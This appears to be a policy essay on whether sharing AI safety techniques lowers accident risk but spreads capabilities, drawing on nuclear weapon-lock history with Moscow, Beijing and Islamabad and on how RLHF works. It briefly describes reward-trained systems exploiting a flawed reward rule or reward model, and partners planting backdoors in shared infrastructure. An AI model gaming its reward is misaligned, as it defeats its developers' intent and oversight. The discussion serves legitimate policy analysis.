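# Weighing accident risk against proliferation when sharing AI safety techniques

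## How sharing a safety technique can lower one risk and raise another

An AI safety technique is a method for making an AI system less likely to do harm, such as a way of training a model to follow instructions, or a test that shows, before release, whether the model could help someone break into a computer network. The company, university group or government institute that develops a technique has to decide how much of it to explain, and to whom. A full explanation lets other developers make their systems safer. This also benefits people elsewhere, because an accident with a system in one country may do damage in others. But some techniques also make a system more useful, or include knowledge that helps others build more powerful ones. Explaining those techniques in detail lowers the risk of accidents but raises the risk that dangerous capabilities will spread.

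Governments, like companies, face this choice. On 10 November 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A best practice can be a sentence of advice or a working set of tests with instructions, and the two differ a good deal in what they reveal.

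### What the terms cover

Accident risk is the risk of harm from a system that behaves in ways its developers and users did not intend. Misuse risk is the risk of harm from a system that someone deliberately uses to do damage. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) mention car autopilots that create new dangers on the road, an accident risk, and facial recognition that helps a government suppress political speech, a misuse risk. They add a third category, structural risk, for harms that fit neither description well, such as job losses or a greater chance of war. A technology causes these harms by changing the conditions around it.

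In nuclear policy, proliferation means the spread or growth of nuclear arsenals. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, uses the word for the spread of information about how to build AI systems with greater offensive or dual-use capabilities. Dual-use capabilities have both civilian and military uses, or both beneficial and harmful ones. The brief's example is the ability to write sophisticated computer code, which helps both a bank's programmers and people who attack banks. This definition is so wide that sharing a way to make a model better at programming counts as proliferation, even if nobody involved intends to build a weapon.

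Guest and Williams give two reasons why proliferation can lead to accidents as well as misuse. First, if a lagging developer catches up, the race gets closer, and both sides have more reason to cut corners on safety. Second, the more developers there are who know how to build powerful systems, the more likely it is that one of them will be careless enough to cause a catastrophe. So sharing a technique can make each system safer while increasing the number of systems that might go wrong.

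A capability externality is a gain in a system's general usefulness or power that comes as a side effect of a safety technique. The usual reference for the term is *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk, a risk that could permanently curtail humanity's future. The paper uses a chart with a model's score on some safety measure on one axis and its general capabilities, such as accuracy and reasoning on typical tasks, on the other. A researcher who wants a better safety score than model A's could build model B, which is safer but no more capable, or model C, which is both safer and more capable. C's extra capability is the externality. It may help or harm overall safety, because a more intelligent model can avoid more mistakes but can also do more damage. C's higher safety score therefore does not show that the world is safer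 with C in it.

A model can become more truthful, for example, by getting more facts right, by being confident only when it is likely to be correct, or by not asserting what it has reason to think false. Getting more facts right is a gain in capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise researchers who want a clear safety benefit to work on calibration (the match between confidence and accuracy) and honesty. They also ask researchers to measure both the improvement on the safety goal and the change in a proxy for general capability, such as accuracy on a standard set of images.

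Their chart doesn't show who gets the extra capability, which may matter most to a government. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) separates two worries: joint safety research might advance the world's most capable systems, whoever owns them, or it might help a rival more than it helps the country in the lead. If the rival already uses a technique, sharing it does little harm of the second kind, however large its externality.

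### Four routes from safety to proliferation

Sharing a safety technique can raise proliferation risk most directly by making a system more useful. Better control over a system's behaviour helps with almost any purpose, good or bad. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people rate more highly. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from an American research organisation, notes that RLHF can steer a system towards Chinese Communist Party ideology just as well as towards freedom and equality. Cutting a few sensitive passages from the explanation would not reduce this risk much, because the same procedure produces both the safety and the usefulness.

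Sometimes the technique itself offers little to a rival, but the research behind it yields an insight that helps build stronger systems. Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output, and much of it aims to check whether a system is safe to use. Guest and Williams say that such work seems to have contributed to Hyena, a model design that can take in longer stretches of text. RAND adds that more efficient designs like this are no safer, but developers with less computing power can use them, including Chinese developers under US export controls on advanced chips. This risk is difficult to guard against because a researcher who publishes a finding about the inside of a network can hardly know which reader will use it to build a better one.

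A technique's details can also be dangerous. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, and one that tests skill at cyberattacks contains cyberattack exercises. RAND points out that a developer could use these exercises to train the skill into a model. Other details reveal how advanced the sharer is. Guest and Williams call this unintended capabilities disclosure: information about the level of a country's offensive or dual-use AI gets out against its government's wishes. They note that a company may have similar secrets to protect. Some advice about testing applies only to systems above a certain level of ability, so anyone who offers it implies that they have such a system.

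A rival can use that knowledge to prepare for the other side's strengths, aim at a weakness, or act more boldly because it is less uncertain. It is less clear whether disclosure also speeds up a race. Guest and Williams cite two formal models of technology races with different results. In one, more disclosure makes the race more dangerous, while in the other it does so only where a small lead in performance makes a developer much more likely to reach the new technology first. Both models treat developers as unified actors that maximise expected utility, which real companies and governments may well not be.

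The remaining route is risk compensation, which means taking more risk because a safety measure has made an activity safer. A recipient that trusts its systems more may deploy more of them, in riskier places, even if it has gained no dangerous knowledge. RAND gives a nuclear example, the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from being used without authorization. American policymakers hesitated to give the technology to Pakistan because they feared that firmer control over launch would lead it to keep its weapons at higher readiness. With AI, the worry is that an army would put a somewhat safer but still unreliable system into a role where a failure could start a crisis. How often people behave this way is an empirical question. This is not strictly proliferation in Guest and Williams's sense, since the recipient learns nothing about building a stronger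 system. It is closer to the nuclear sense, in which a state's existing arsenal can grow or become more dangerous.

### How much to explain

Between silence and full disclosure there are several stopping points. Take a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Its developer could share:

- the concept, that developers should run such a test before release, and roughly how it works;
- the results, such as the share of attacks that the developer's own model completed;
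- the full method, with the exercises, the scoring software and the instructions for running them;
- hands-on help, in which engineers who have run the test get it working alongside the recipient's staff.

Hands-on help passes on tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people learn mainly by working together. A team that already has a test may need this knowledge to run it properly.

The danger does not rise evenly from the top of this list to the bottom. Results reveal almost nothing about how to attack a network, but they reveal a lot about how capable the developer's model is. The full method can do the reverse. Guest and Williams explain that evaluators often use careful prompting or extra training to draw out a capability, so that they don't underestimate it. A complete account of the test may therefore also serve as a guide to acquiring the skill. Close cooperation brings a hazard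 unrelated to the technique's content. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a hostile partner could plant a backdoor, a hidden way in, while working on shared infrastructure.

How much the recipient needs to become safer varies just as widely. The United States shared basic PAL designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s, and Bucknall and colleagues attribute this partly to the early locks being simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about weapons. A technique that works only after months of adjustment to a particular system cannot be shared so easily.

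### Who hears it

AI companies publish some of their safety work openly, even though open publication reaches everyone and can't be undone. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, attributes this to a division between safety research and performance research, so a company can release its work on evaluations or on tracing where content came from while keeping its performance research private. The division holds for some techniques, but RLHF counts as both safety and performance research.

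Companies can also exchange techniques with each other. Askell and colleagues describe responsible development as a collective action problem, in which many companies would prefer that everyone took more care, but a company that takes care alone may fall behind its competitors. They argue that cooperation is easier when a company loses little if others don't reciprocate, and when those others gain little by not reciprocating. Both conditions are harder to meet when a safety technique also makes models much more capable, because a competitor can use it to improve its product without sharing anything in return. Competition law also complicates cooperation. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), which favours more cooperation, draws on US antitrust guidelines from 2000 that recognised that consumers may benefit when competitors work together.

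Track II dialogues are unofficial talks between private citizens of different countries, such as researchers and former officials. If some serving officials join, diplomats call the talks track 1.5. Official talks between Washington and Beijing have been less frequent. The two governments held a dedicated meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that they agreed in September 2026 to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Experts interviewed for Voice of America's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected the two countries to set up a system for notifying each other of serious incidents, but not to cooperate on technology. Bessent's exchange of testing practices would go somewhat further.

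Techniques spread from one of these channels to another. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers work together more than researchers from any other pair of countries. A government achieves little by keeping a technique out of official talks if the method has already appeared in a joint paper.

### The question of priority

Not everyone thinks there is much of a trade-off. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* holds that sharing much of what safety researchers learn is often in every party's interest, "at little to no competitive cost". Guest and Williams agree that some fields of safety research carry little proliferation risk, and they spend most of their brief looking for topics that experts can discuss without much danger. But they think many technical insights about safety will contribute to proliferation at least somewhat.

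Another argument for openness is that China's researchers will eventually discover most of the same techniques, so secrecy only delays them. RAND agrees that this is partly true but replies that a lead of even a few months could be an important advantage, especially if progress at the leading companies becomes much faster. That reply applies only to techniques that add to capability, because delaying a technique that only prevents accidents does harm and brings no benefit.

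Better measurement could settle part of this disagreement, but not all of it. Suppose two officials agree on every fact, including that sharing a certain technique would halve a rival's chance of a serious AI accident and bring that rival a year closer to a system that can attack power grids. They could still disagree about whether to share it, because one fears the accident more and the other fears the attack more. Their disagreement is about how much proliferation risk to accept for a given reduction in accident risk. Guest and Williams note that detailed discussion of techniques that make systems more useful might reduce accidents but increase proliferation risk. They say that how to weigh the two is outside the scope of their brief, and that they would welcome further analysis of it.

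Past cases can show how well founded the fears of accidents and proliferation were, but they cannot rank the two. For a lock on a warhead or a training method for a chatbot, we can ask what its owners shared, in how much detail, what people feared would result, and what happened. The effect of sharing is usually the hardest to establish, because the recipient might have worked out the technique alone.

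## Nuclear weapon locks: shared with Moscow, withheld from Beijing and Islamabad

Over about four decades, the United States repeatedly had to decide how much to tell other nuclear powers about permissive action links (PALs), which are locks on nuclear weapons, and related ways of keeping warheads safe. In *Keep your enemies safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four of these decisions, using archives and 20 interviews. American officials explained the idea of the lock to the Soviet Union in 1962, a very tense point in the Cold War, and American and Russian scientists worked together on warhead safety from 1994 to 2007. The United States did not give the locks to China or Pakistan, even though it was on better terms with both than it had been with the Soviet Union in 1962.

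Ding thinks the complexity of the locks accounts for much of this pattern. An official can explain a simple lock in a speech, but sharing a complex one takes tacit knowledge, which few governments will let their weapons scientists pass on to people they don't trust.

### From a coded switch to a lock inside the weapon

A nuclear weapon detonates when conventional explosives, armed and fired by an electrical system, compress its nuclear material. A permissive action link (PAL) is a switch in that system that blocks the arming signal until someone enters the right code, whatever else the crew does. Entering the code lets the crew continue the normal procedure but doesn't itself launch or detonate the weapon. Higher commanders keep the code and release it when the president has authorized use.

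In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for American nuclear weapons stationed in NATO countries. Allied forces were to deliver some of these weapons with their own aircraft and missiles, and officials worried that an ally, a rogue officer or a thief might use one without American consent. The government gave the project its highest priority in a US National Security Council memorandum of 22 March 1963, *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL*.

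The early devices were simple. The US Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) calls PALs "coded switches" that supplement the administrative controls over a weapon's use. The Pershing missile had an electromechanical switch with one four-digit code, and a similar type for bombs worked from a controller in the cockpit. Four digits allow 10,000 codes, so a thief could test all of them in about 28 hours at one every ten seconds. Someone who understood the wiring might also bypass the switch, so a lock like this mainly gives guards time to arrive.

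Later PALs have longer codes and shut down after a few wrong guesses. If a six-digit lock allows ten tries, a guesser has one chance in 100,000. The lock also sits deep inside the weapon among essential parts, so a thief who tries to reach it is likely to ruin the weapon.

These changes made the lock harder to share as well as harder to break. An engineer can understand a combination switch without knowing much about the warhead behind it, but a lock placed among the warhead's components has to suit that warhead. Anyone who helps install one needs to know where the circuits run and what happens if someone drills through the casing. The recipient would have to reveal its design to the helper, and the helper's advice would reveal something about how its own weapons work.

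A PAL guards against deliberate use by the wrong person, while other features guard against accidents. Insensitive high explosive is hard to set off by fire or impact, and a weapon with one-point safety will not produce a significant nuclear yield if its explosive detonates at a single point. When scientists from different countries discussed warhead safety, they often meant all of these features, which differ in how much they reveal about a bomb's design.

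### The Soviet Union, 1961–1963

In December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, John McNaughton, the general counsel of the US Defense Department, described PALs at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He spoke publicly so that the news could reach Moscow without negotiation. American scientists also brought the idea to Soviet colleagues through Pugwash, an informal international network of scientists and public figures who try to reduce the risk of war. The Americans shared the idea with a rival because a missile fired by a Soviet officer without permission would kill as many Americans as one fired under orders.

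Some officials in Washington objected that safer Soviet missiles would go on alert more readily. A government that doesn't fully trust its crews can keep warheads apart from missiles, but joining them in a crisis takes time. If a lock lets the government keep the two together without losing control, its forces can fire sooner, and the other side gets less warning. The officials who wanted to share the idea prevailed in 1962. The political scientists Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou later included this kind of worry in a formal model.

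The concept alone was enough. Soviet engineers had built hydrogen bombs and put a man into orbit, so they did not need American help to make a combination lock. They could use the news that the Americans thought such a lock worth having, and that it need not make a weapon useless in an emergency. Neither fact would help anyone design a better warhead. The United States also had little advanced know-how to protect at this stage; the memorandum that gave its own PAL project top priority came three months after McNaughton's speech.

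The Soviet Union later had coded locks, but it is hard to say how much the American hint contributed, because Soviet leaders already kept tight central control over their warheads and had their own reasons to fear a disobedient officer. This episode is therefore better evidence that sharing the concept did almost no harm than that it helped.

### China, 1990–1999

Ding's Chinese episode covers the years when American and Chinese weapons laboratories built up contacts, China sought PAL technology, and a political scandal in Washington ended the exchanges. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, did much to set up these exchanges. His recollections in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (Hecker, 2026) provide an insider's check on Ding's account, though he is also defending a policy he fought for.

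He dates a Chinese request for PALs to well before 1990. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director who had moved to private industry, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts gave him free access to the base and asked many questions about American weapons, most of which he said he did not answer. He brought home their request for help with PALs. Energy Department officials refused, saying the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. Agnew thought this very short-sighted.

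The legal argument was debatable. The treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to help non-nuclear-weapon states make or acquire nuclear weapons, but China counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it exploded a nuclear device in 1964, before the 1967 cutoff. A lock is also not a nuclear weapon. American secrecy law was a separate obstacle, and the officials may have had other worries that they did not share with Agnew. They turned China down 17 years before the scandal that people usually blame.

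The contacts still grew. In June 1990 a group from Los Alamos visited Lop Nur and other weapons sites. Two of the five visitors were full-fledged weapons scientists and three worked in intelligence analysis. Hecker writes that the Chinese hosts knew this and still gave the group extraordinary access. He went to China twice himself in 1994. He and his colleagues came to believe that Chinese designers had built their warheads for reliability and relied on strict procedures to keep them safe. The warheads apparently lacked one-point safety and insensitive high explosive. If so, Chinese weapons were more vulnerable to accidents and terrorists than American ones, and the case for helping was strong.

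Hecker wanted to start with basic research, because he thought scientists who had worked together on harmless subjects would learn to trust each other. He also proposed work on converting defence laboratories to civilian uses, controlling nuclear materials, and weapons safety. His Chinese hosts had expressed particular interest in weapons safety. In July 1994 the State Department approved exchanges between the laboratories but limited them to nonproliferation and safeguards, the measures that track nuclear material. A committee from six government bodies supervised the work. According to Hecker, most officials in Washington worried about Chinese espionage and China's possible links to the weapons programmes of Pakistan and North Korea.

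This restriction matters for Ding's argument because, as the programme moved towards safeguards and brought in civilian institutes, Los Alamos lost the close ties with Chinese warhead designers that any later help with a PAL would have required. The two sides still did some useful work. In June 1998 they spent a week at a civilian institute in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear materials, and Los Alamos hoped that such successes would eventually lead to talks about weapons safety.

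The Cox report ended that hope. In 1998 a US House committee under Christopher Cox began to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. It later widened the inquiry to the weapons laboratories, because a Chinese informant had given the CIA evidence in 1995 that China had detailed information on the W-88, an advanced American submarine warhead. The committee concluded that China had stolen designs for the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons. After newspapers reported the story in 1999, the laboratory exchanges stopped, and the Chinese government cut off contact with the US Energy Department's laboratories for several years.

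An expert panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the damage the same year and was more measured. It concluded that China had obtained classified information by espionage, which had probably sped up parts of its weapons development. But it thought Chinese designers had more likely used the information to guide their own work than to copy American warheads. The panel also recommended a separate assessment of scientific contacts with China, and noted their possible value for safety and for control over weapons. Hecker complains that Congress and the administration ignored this last point. He adds that nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos. Wen Ho Lee, who worked at the laboratory, pleaded guilty to mishandling restricted information, but prosecutors did not charge him with passing it to China.

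Attempts to restart the exchanges failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of Chinese nuclear weapons research, wanted it to state that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who headed the US nuclear weapons agency, could get Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial", and Qian would not drop his condition. The Cox report had humiliated Chinese weapons scientists too, since many people in China now believed the scientists had stolen their best ideas.

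The Los Alamos scientists wrote in 1994 that Russia might already have helped China with PALs. This was an opinion, and Hecker's later review of Russian publications shows that the two countries' weapons institutes cooperated from 1992, but mostly on the science behind weapons rather than on safety. If Russia did help with PALs, China learned about the locks despite the American refusal.

### Pakistan, 1998–2003

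Pakistan tested its first nuclear weapons in 1998. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials feared that terrorists, or sympathizers inside the Pakistani armed forces, might get hold of one. To prevent this, the United States spent about 100 million dollars on a programme that stayed secret until 2007. It provided training and fairly basic equipment, such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and devices for detecting nuclear material, but withheld permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon.

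Many nuclear specialists in the American government had favoured offering Pakistan the locks, because few arsenals seemed to need them more. Others feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from them. Officials also raised the worry about higher readiness again.

The legal problem was more serious with Pakistan than with China. Pakistan had tested too late to count as a nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the treaty forbids helping countries without that status "in any way" to manufacture or acquire nuclear weapons. The wording does not settle whether this ban covers locks. On a strict reading it does, because better locks help a country maintain a usable arsenal. A looser reading would permit them, since a lock does not help anyone manufacture a weapon and a treaty meant to reduce nuclear danger should not prevent countries from making existing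 weapons safer.

Pakistani officials also objected, because they feared an American lock might contain a hidden off switch. The fear was reasonable, since a buyer who can't examine every component of a lock can't know whether the supplier has kept a code for itself. In a war with India, Pakistan might have found that its weapons worked only with American approval.

The United States could have tried to remove this suspicion by handing over complete designs and letting Pakistani engineers build the lock themselves, but that would have revealed much more about American technology. With a device this complex, the details that would have reassured Pakistan were the same ones the United States wanted to protect. Helicopters and goggles avoided this problem because Pakistan could use them to guard its bases without bringing an American design near a warhead.

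Pakistani officials later said they had developed their own coded locks. Outsiders can't tell how good these are, or how much sooner Pakistan would have had them with American help.

### Russia, 1994–2007

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, its weapons laboratories ran short of money, and American officials feared that warheads, nuclear materials or unpaid scientists would end up in the wrong hands. Hecker first visited the Russian counterparts of Los Alamos and Livermore in 1992. American and Russian scientists began with joint research, then worked on securing nuclear materials, with considerable independence from both governments. Hecker had hoped to repeat this sequence in China.

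In December 1994 the two governments agreed on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which officially permitted the scientists to discuss the safety of the weapons themselves. It produced TOBOS, among other work, a joint project on technology for monitoring nuclear weapons. Such projects are hard to carry out by exchanging papers, because equipment that operates close to a warhead must not create a new hazard. Its designers need to discuss what can go wrong with a weapon and then test their answers. Ding treats the Russian episode as his main example of a complex technology that crossed a border because the experts had already learned to work together.

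Even with trust between them, the Americans withheld some information from the Russians. Ding also describes "negative guidance", in which an expert listens to the other side's plan and speaks up only when it is going wrong. This way, the Russians could avoid a mistake without seeing an American design. American scientists had worked similarly with France in the 1970s, when they wanted to help with French weapons but the law restricted what they could disclose.

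Negative guidance has two limits. First, each objection still gives away a little information by ruling out some possible designs, and in principle 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one design from about a million. Second, the recipient must be able to produce a serious plan. Russian designers could do that easily after 715 Soviet nuclear tests, but a country with a much younger programme would have more trouble, and its helper would be tempted to explain the answer outright.

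### How well Ding's explanation holds up

| Episode | What was at stake | Ties between weapons experts | What the United States shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1961–1963 | The first coded switches | Occasional meetings | The concept |
| China, 1990–1999 | Modern PALs and weapons safety | Growing, then broken off | Help with safeguards, but no PALs |
| Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Modern PALs | Few | Basic security equipment, but no PALs |
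| Russia, 1994–2007 | Warhead safety and monitoring | Close | Joint technical work, with limits on disclosure |

The pattern fits Ding's thesis. The United States could share simple technology with a rival whose scientists American experts hardly knew, but it shared complex technology only with the country whose scientists had worked closely with American ones. The Pakistani episode also supports the thesis, because the United States gave Pakistan the simple equipment and withheld the complex devices at the same time, which a general wish to help or punish Pakistan can't explain.

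Friendship between governments doesn't explain much either. The United States treated Pakistan as an important partner after 2001, yet told it less about locks than it had told the Soviet Union, its main enemy, in 1962. Political decisions about which scientists could meet had more influence. The State Department steered the Chinese exchanges away from weapons designers, and the Cox report ended the exchanges. In both cases a government's decision partly caused the lack of trust between experts, so that lack of trust isn't a fully separate explanation for why the government withheld the technology.

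Law explains the pattern somewhat better. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not exist in 1962, and when it came into force in 1970 it classified the Soviet Union as a nuclear-weapon state and Pakistan as a non-nuclear-weapon state. But China was also classified as a nuclear-weapon state and still did not get PALs. The refusal that Agnew brought back from Washington suggests that officials could cite the treaty even where its text gave them weak support, yet they found ways to help France and Russia within the rules. The law made some transfers harder, but how much harder seems to have depended on how much officials wanted to make them.

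Fear of proliferation is the hardest rival explanation to rule out, because it predicts the same result in all four episodes. The United States may simply have shared the locks only with countries that had little left to learn about warhead design. The Soviet Union in 1962 and Russia in 1994 already had large, advanced arsenals, so an American who let something slip would probably have told them little that was new. China had carried out only 45 or 46 nuclear tests by 1996, against 1,054 for the United States, and Pakistan was only beginning, so both had much more to gain. Hecker himself says that Americans worked with the Russians as peers, while the Chinese would have had more to learn.

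Four cases are too few to distinguish this explanation from Ding's, especially when the same state decided whether to share in all four. It would help to find a country with a young weapons programme whose scientists had close ties to American ones, and to see whether it received a complex device. American work on safeguards in China comes close. From 1984 Chinese specialists took courses at American laboratories, and by July 1994 five of them had completed long stays at Los Alamos or Brookhaven. They went on to build China's system for tracking nuclear material. Building it took a lot of tacit knowledge, which China received even though it had much to learn.

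So a technology's complexity did not by itself lead the United States to withhold it. Safeguards and modern PALs are both complex, but safeguards reveal little about how to build a warhead, while a modern PAL sits inside one. Ding's thesis seems right that a government can't share a complex device without experts who know and trust each other. It is less convincing as an explanation of why a government wants to share in the first place, a decision in which the fear of giving away weapons secrets may have mattered more.

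The importance of trust is also hard to judge from interviews, because scientists such as Hecker, who spent years building relationships abroad, have a motive to believe that those relationships made the difference. Archives help correct for this bias in the older cases, but governments still keep much of the record of the later ones secret.

### Networks that spread safety also leak secrets

Ding argues that complex safety technology moves through networks of scientists who talk freely, and that the same networks can carry weapons secrets. A government that shuts them down for security loses its means of making a rival's arsenal safer, but leaving them open may help the rival build a better arsenal.

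The Cox report treated the danger mainly as theft. The informant came forward in 1995, and the official exchange programme's joint projects began only in 1997, so the timing doesn't suggest that the programme was the source of the leak. Earlier visits are harder to rule out, since Chinese scientists had been coming to Los Alamos since 1978. Hecker thinks no one can tell from public information how much China's weapons programme gained from the designs the informant revealed.

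Hecker also describes leaks that involve no theft. In his view, the Chinese were more interested in how Americans ran a weapons laboratory than in the details of any particular warhead. Visitors and returning students took home knowledge of how American scientists check computer codes against experiments and how universities supply the laboratories with talent. China's main weapons institute later rebuilt itself along similar lines. Hecker thinks knowledge of how to run such an institution could stay useful indefinitely, whereas facts about a particular weapon soon go out of date.

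This makes the conundrum worse than debates about espionage suggest. Guards and classification rules can protect a drawing of the W-88, but they are much less useful against a visitor who notices how his hosts organize an experiment. Tacit knowledge makes close cooperation valuable for safety, but it is also the hardest thing to withhold once cooperation begins.

Even work on safety alone can be hard to separate from work on better weapons. In October 1994, Hecker's Chinese hosts told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve weapons safety. That same week, without his knowledge, China conducted a test at Lop Nur. Hecker cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who reports that the test was meant to demonstrate the principles for a new generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. The safety claim had some basis, because in July 1996 China said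 it had demonstrated insensitive high explosive in its last test. The test series produced warheads that were smaller and lighter as well as safer.

But information leaked through the networks in both directions. The American visitors of 1990 and 1994 learned more about China's weapons establishment than their government had known before. The Americans lost that access after the Cox report. American laboratories went on helping China's civilian nuclear sector, and before the 2008 Olympics they and Chinese agencies improved protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. A joint training centre for nuclear security opened outside Beijing in 2016. Hecker is confident that these efforts made all Chinese nuclear sites more secure, but he also admits that the Americans aren't sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because they had lost direct contact with it.

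Unofficial contacts have filled a small part of the gap. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford University programme that brought American and Chinese nuclear experts together between 2014 and 2020. Scientists from China's weapons institutes took part, and the subjects included protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, reported that competition between the two countries had derailed official engagement on nuclear security (NTI, 2026). In July 2026, the nonprofit and two Chinese organizations held an unofficial dialogue at the training centre.

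AI researchers are still looking for a counterpart of the PAL. RAND draws two lessons for AI from this history, and they are difficult to follow together. Contact between experts now may make cooperation possible later, but the United States might do better to avoid technical matters with China and discuss risk management procedures or incident reporting instead. Talks limited to procedures would give away less, but Hecker's experience in the 1990s suggests that they would also build fewer of the working relationships that a complex safety technique may one day need. The Chinese weapons scientists he dealt with had little interest in cooperation that stopped at safeguards. In 2004 their former director told him that only about 100 of the institute's 20,000 employees worked in that area.

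## Training models on human preferences: a published safety method that made chatbots useful

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind described reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in a public paper in 2017, partly because they worried about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. No government decided who should learn about the method. In 2022 it helped turn a language model into ChatGPT, and developers in many countries, including China, now train their models on human preferences. People who worry about the same dangers still disagree about whether publishing the method was a good idea.

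### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, much of it from the internet. That gives it a lot of knowledge but little tendency to help. Someone who types a question may get a list of further questions, because web pages often contain such lists. RLHF makes helpful continuations more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI did this for a family of models called InstructGPT.

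OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts (the requests that users type in). It then trained its language model, GPT-3, to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next the contractors compared answers. For each of about 33,000 prompts they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. If answer A has the score a and answer B has the score b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is:

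P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Training compares this prediction with a contractor's choice, and the error is the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of that choice. If the contractor chose A, the error is 0.31, and training widens the gap between the scores slightly. If the contractor chose B, the error is 1.31, and training narrows the gap by a larger step. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the contractors' choices, roughly the rate at which two contractors agreed with each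 other.

In the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Without a brake, this process tends to find answers that the reward model overrates, because the reward model is only an approximation of what people like. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the model that had learned from the contractors' examples. An answer with the score a is then worth:

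a − β × ln(new probability / starting probability)

β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers and the starting model gives each a 50% chance. With β at 0.5, the best trade-off is to produce A 88% of the time. With β at 0.1, the model would produce A almost every time, even if the reward model had mistakenly scored it too highly.

These steps are the same whatever the raters prefer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned GPT-3 with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

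### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) addresses the difficulty of specifying a goal. Reinforcement learning trains a system to earn as much reward as it can, and someone has to write the rule that sets the reward. Nobody knows how to write that rule well for a task such as scrambling an egg. A system trained on a bad rule may earn a high reward while doing something its designers never wanted, and the paper links this problem to wider concerns that AI systems' objectives will not match human values. Its solution is to have people judge behaviour that they can recognize but can't define.

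In the experiments, contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did during training. Needing so little human feedback was the main advance, because earlier researchers had already tried the basic approach on simpler tasks.

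Christiano and colleagues wanted to make AI safer, but they also hoped to extend reinforcement learning to the many tasks that have no clear reward rule. They therefore expected from the start that their method would make AI more capable.

OpenAI later used the method to train language models to summarize text, and then, with InstructGPT, to handle the whole range of requests that its customers sent. In the best-known result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 received a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. These figures measure how much raters liked the answers, and don't show that the small model knew more than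 the large one.

Reinforcement learning produced only part of this gain. Training GPT-3 to imitate the contractors' examples had already improved it considerably, and contractors preferred the full method to imitation alone about 73% of the time.

The results on safety were more mixed. On tasks based on a given text, such as summarization, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when prompted to be respectful, but it was not significantly less biased. OpenAI had prioritized helpfulness in the training data, even for potentially harmful requests, and left the harder design decisions to later work. The paper is therefore stronger evidence that preference training makes a model useful than that it makes one safe.

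This gain in usefulness is the method's capability externality. Customers who wanted a model to do what they asked would have noticed it at once, but the usual tests would hardly have revealed it. InstructGPT at first did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax", and they greatly reduced it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. A researcher who used only such scores to measure general capability could have concluded that RLHF made models slightly less capable.

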